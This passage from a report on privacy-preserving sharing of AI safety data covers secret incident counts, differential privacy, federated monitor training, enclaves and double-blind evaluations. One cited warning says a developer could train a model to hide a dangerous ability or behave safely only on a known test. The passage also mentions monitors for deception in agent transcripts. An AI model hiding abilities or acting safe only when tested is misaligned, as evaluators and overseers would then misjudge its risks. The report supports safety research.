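Each developer adds up the shares in its column and announces the last two digits. The four announced numbers add up to 112, and the last two digits of that sum give the total, 12 incidents. B has seen only the number 17 from A, and A would have been just as likely to send 17 if it had 50 incidents instead of three. The method works as long as the total is below 100, and a larger modulus would allow more incidents.

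Companies have used a related technique on real security incidents. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a system called SCRAM with seven large companies averaging $24 billion in annual revenue. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, the companies contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents, including which of nearly 200 standard precautions had failed. The researchers could calculate with the data without being able to read it, and each company then used its own key to help decrypt only the results.

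The totals showed that every company said it had blocked access to unauthorized ports, the network entry points that hackers look for, yet attacks through such ports accounted for many of the most expensive losses. An AI version could show which safeguards most often fail even though every developer has them. Simple counts would require little computation. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a prototype that counted malware events across institutions, using made-up data, and encryption added a negligible delay.

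### What a secret total can still reveal

Encryption hides the numbers that go into a calculation, but the result can still reveal them. If only developers A and B took part, with counts of 3 and 0, the total would be 3, and A could subtract its own count to learn that B had none. If C and D also took part and the total were 12, B, C and D could collude by adding their counts to get 9 and subtracting that from 12 to get A's 3. A pool could refuse to publish totals from very small groups, a rule that American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) also suggests on antitrust grounds, but no such rule can stop three of four members from combining their counts to work out the fourth's.

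Publishing several totals from the same records makes it easier to work out what one developer reported. If a pool of four developers announced 12 incidents overall and 10 among the three that sell coding agents, anyone could work out that the fourth had two. SCRAM has this kind of weakness. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty used the system's published results to work out sensitive information about individual companies.

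The usual remedy is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular contribution was in it. This works well when each contribution is a tiny part of the total. But hiding whether C had seven incidents or none would require noise of about seven, which would make a total of 12 nearly useless. Magrefty found the existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two others. One turns each count into yes-or-no questions that companies sometimes answer at random, and the other groups similar values and reports a summary of each group.

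The calculation can't detect a lie, either. If C entered 1 instead of 7, the total would be 6 and the others would have no reason to doubt it. *Real-time semiparametric regression for distributed data sets* (2013), which uses a similar method to add numbers secretly, explicitly assumes that everyone enters true data. An outside auditor could check some entries against a company's own records, but the company would then have to trust the auditor with those records.

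### Incidents per task

Incident totals need to be divided by the number of tasks run, just as crash counts are divided by miles driven. Suppose A's agents ran 1 million tasks, B's ran 2 million, C's ran 14 million and D's ran 3 million. The group's rate would be 0.6 incidents per million tasks. C had the most incidents, but its rate would be only 0.5 per million, compared with 3 for A.

Task counts are commercially sensitive because they show how much customers use a product. The developers could add these up secretly too, but if they published the total of 20 million, C could subtract its own tasks and learn that its three rivals had run only 6 million between them. A more elaborate calculation could release just the rate of 0.6, which each developer could compare with its own, without giving C a total to subtract from.

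The developers would also have to agree on what a task is, since an agent can work for a minute or a day. They should divide incidents by the number of monitored tasks, not all tasks, because otherwise a company that monitors less would find fewer incidents and look safer. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. If a company with that coverage found seven incidents and the unmonitored work was similar, the true number would be about 35.

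### Training on data that stays at home

*Federated learning* trains one model on several companies' data without bringing the data together. Each company receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A coordinator combines the changes into an improved model and sends it out again. AI developers could use this to build a monitor that reads agents' transcripts and flags hidden errors. Every participating developer would get the monitor without handing over its transcripts.

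Ten competing drug companies used this approach to train models together from 2019 to 2022 in a project called MELLODDY, described by Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Together they had more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The improvements were modest: on the two main measures, the shared models closed 4% and 2% of the gap between the companies' own models and perfect predictions.

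A newer project has reported much larger gains. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in October 2025 that five drug companies had teamed up to train OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Apheris, which provides the technology, says they trained it on 20,167 private structures, none of which left their owners' systems. The share of test cases in which the model correctly predicted how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Apheris has an interest in good results, but the participation of five rivals is evidence that the right technique can overcome some competitive fear. It is weaker evidence that technique can overcome fear of liability or embarrassment, since a protein structure isn't a record of a company's mistake.

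The benefits can be unequal. A former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen that companies that contributed a lot of data to MELLODDY gained little, while those that contributed little gained more. The leading firm in the two-firm model faces the same problem. Members also need common standards for their data. If five AI developers each defined deception differently, a monitor trained on their pooled data would learn from inconsistent labels.

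Even if a company keeps its records on its own systems, someone may be able to infer their contents from the changes it sends back. *When Human Corrections Travel* (2026), which is about robots that learn from people's corrections, notes that a rare correction can be unusually revealing and also unusually important for preventing harm. The same problem applies to AI incidents. Adding up the companies' changes under encryption would hide each company's contribution, but it wouldn't show whether the resulting monitor worked or whether a careless member had made it worse.

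A *secure enclave* can provide more protection. This is hardware that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party sends its data only after checking that the fingerprint matches the software it approved. An enclave could run a joint calculation on incident records or test a model, then release the result and delete the rest.

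In 2024 AISI and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to try evaluating a model without exposing either side's secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. However, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side had any secrets at risk.

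### One private test for every model

Rival companies could also learn from one another by letting an outside evaluator give all their models the same test. The evaluator would keep the questions and models private and release only the scores. The shared test would make these scores easier to compare than those in the companies' own reports.

Leaked questions would make the scores misleading. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions. If 30 of the questions leak into its training data and it memorizes the answers, its expected score rises to 72, although it has learned nothing else. Questions can leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu, Wang, Fan and Liu that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

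*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes special chips for private testing, warns that a developer that knew the questions on a safety test could cheat by training its model to hide a dangerous ability or to behave safely only on the test.

Evaluators usually test a company's model by sending questions to the company's computers, and rely on its promise not to store them. Trask and colleagues tested a way to rely less on such promises. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used an enclave to run private questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model. The questions came from a reserve held by MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google couldn't see the questions, and AVERI couldn't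 see the model's weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

Trask and colleagues call this the first time an evaluator and a developer have both protected real secrets in this way. But AVERI had to trust Google more than the phrase "double blind" suggests. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against its users, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested. Google's service also checked the software's fingerprint, and AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code. The researchers, half of whom work at Google, disclose the last two weaknesses and plan to address them.

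The pilot used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews now slow such tests more than the hardware does. A joint test would multiply that work because every developer would need to approve it. The pilot also involved only one company's models, so a private test of all the main rivals remains a proposal.

Developers learn less from a hidden test than from an open one. A company that learns only that its model failed 8% of the hacking questions doesn't know what to fix. The evaluator could show the company a few failed questions and then retire them, but the evaluator would need a steady supply of new ones. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes.

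### Which method suits which data

For each kind of data, the table gives the least revealing form of sharing that would still teach other developers something. Sharing an attack method means revealing the attack itself, because developers can't reliably block an attack they haven't seen.

| Data | Least revealing useful method | What other developers learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | A neutral host tries it on every member's model and sends it, without the finder's name, to those it works on | The attack | Forum members exchange jailbreaks; testing them first is a proposal |
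| Near-miss narrative | A reconstructed scenario, with a sentence on the suspected cause | Whether their own models fail in the same way | AISI has rebuilt a public incident; regular exchange is a proposal |
| Incident count | A secret calculation that releases only the group's rate per monitored task | How their own rate compares | Companies have pooled cyberattack data secretly; doing so for AI incidents is a proposal |
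| Dangerous-capability score | An outside evaluator says only whether any model has passed an agreed danger level | Whether the danger has arrived, but not at which company | Outside evaluators test individual companies' models; a joint answer is a proposal |
| Test set | An outside evaluator runs it in an enclave and keeps the questions | Their own score and the group's average | Google DeepMind and AVERI have run a pilot; a test across rivals is a proposal |
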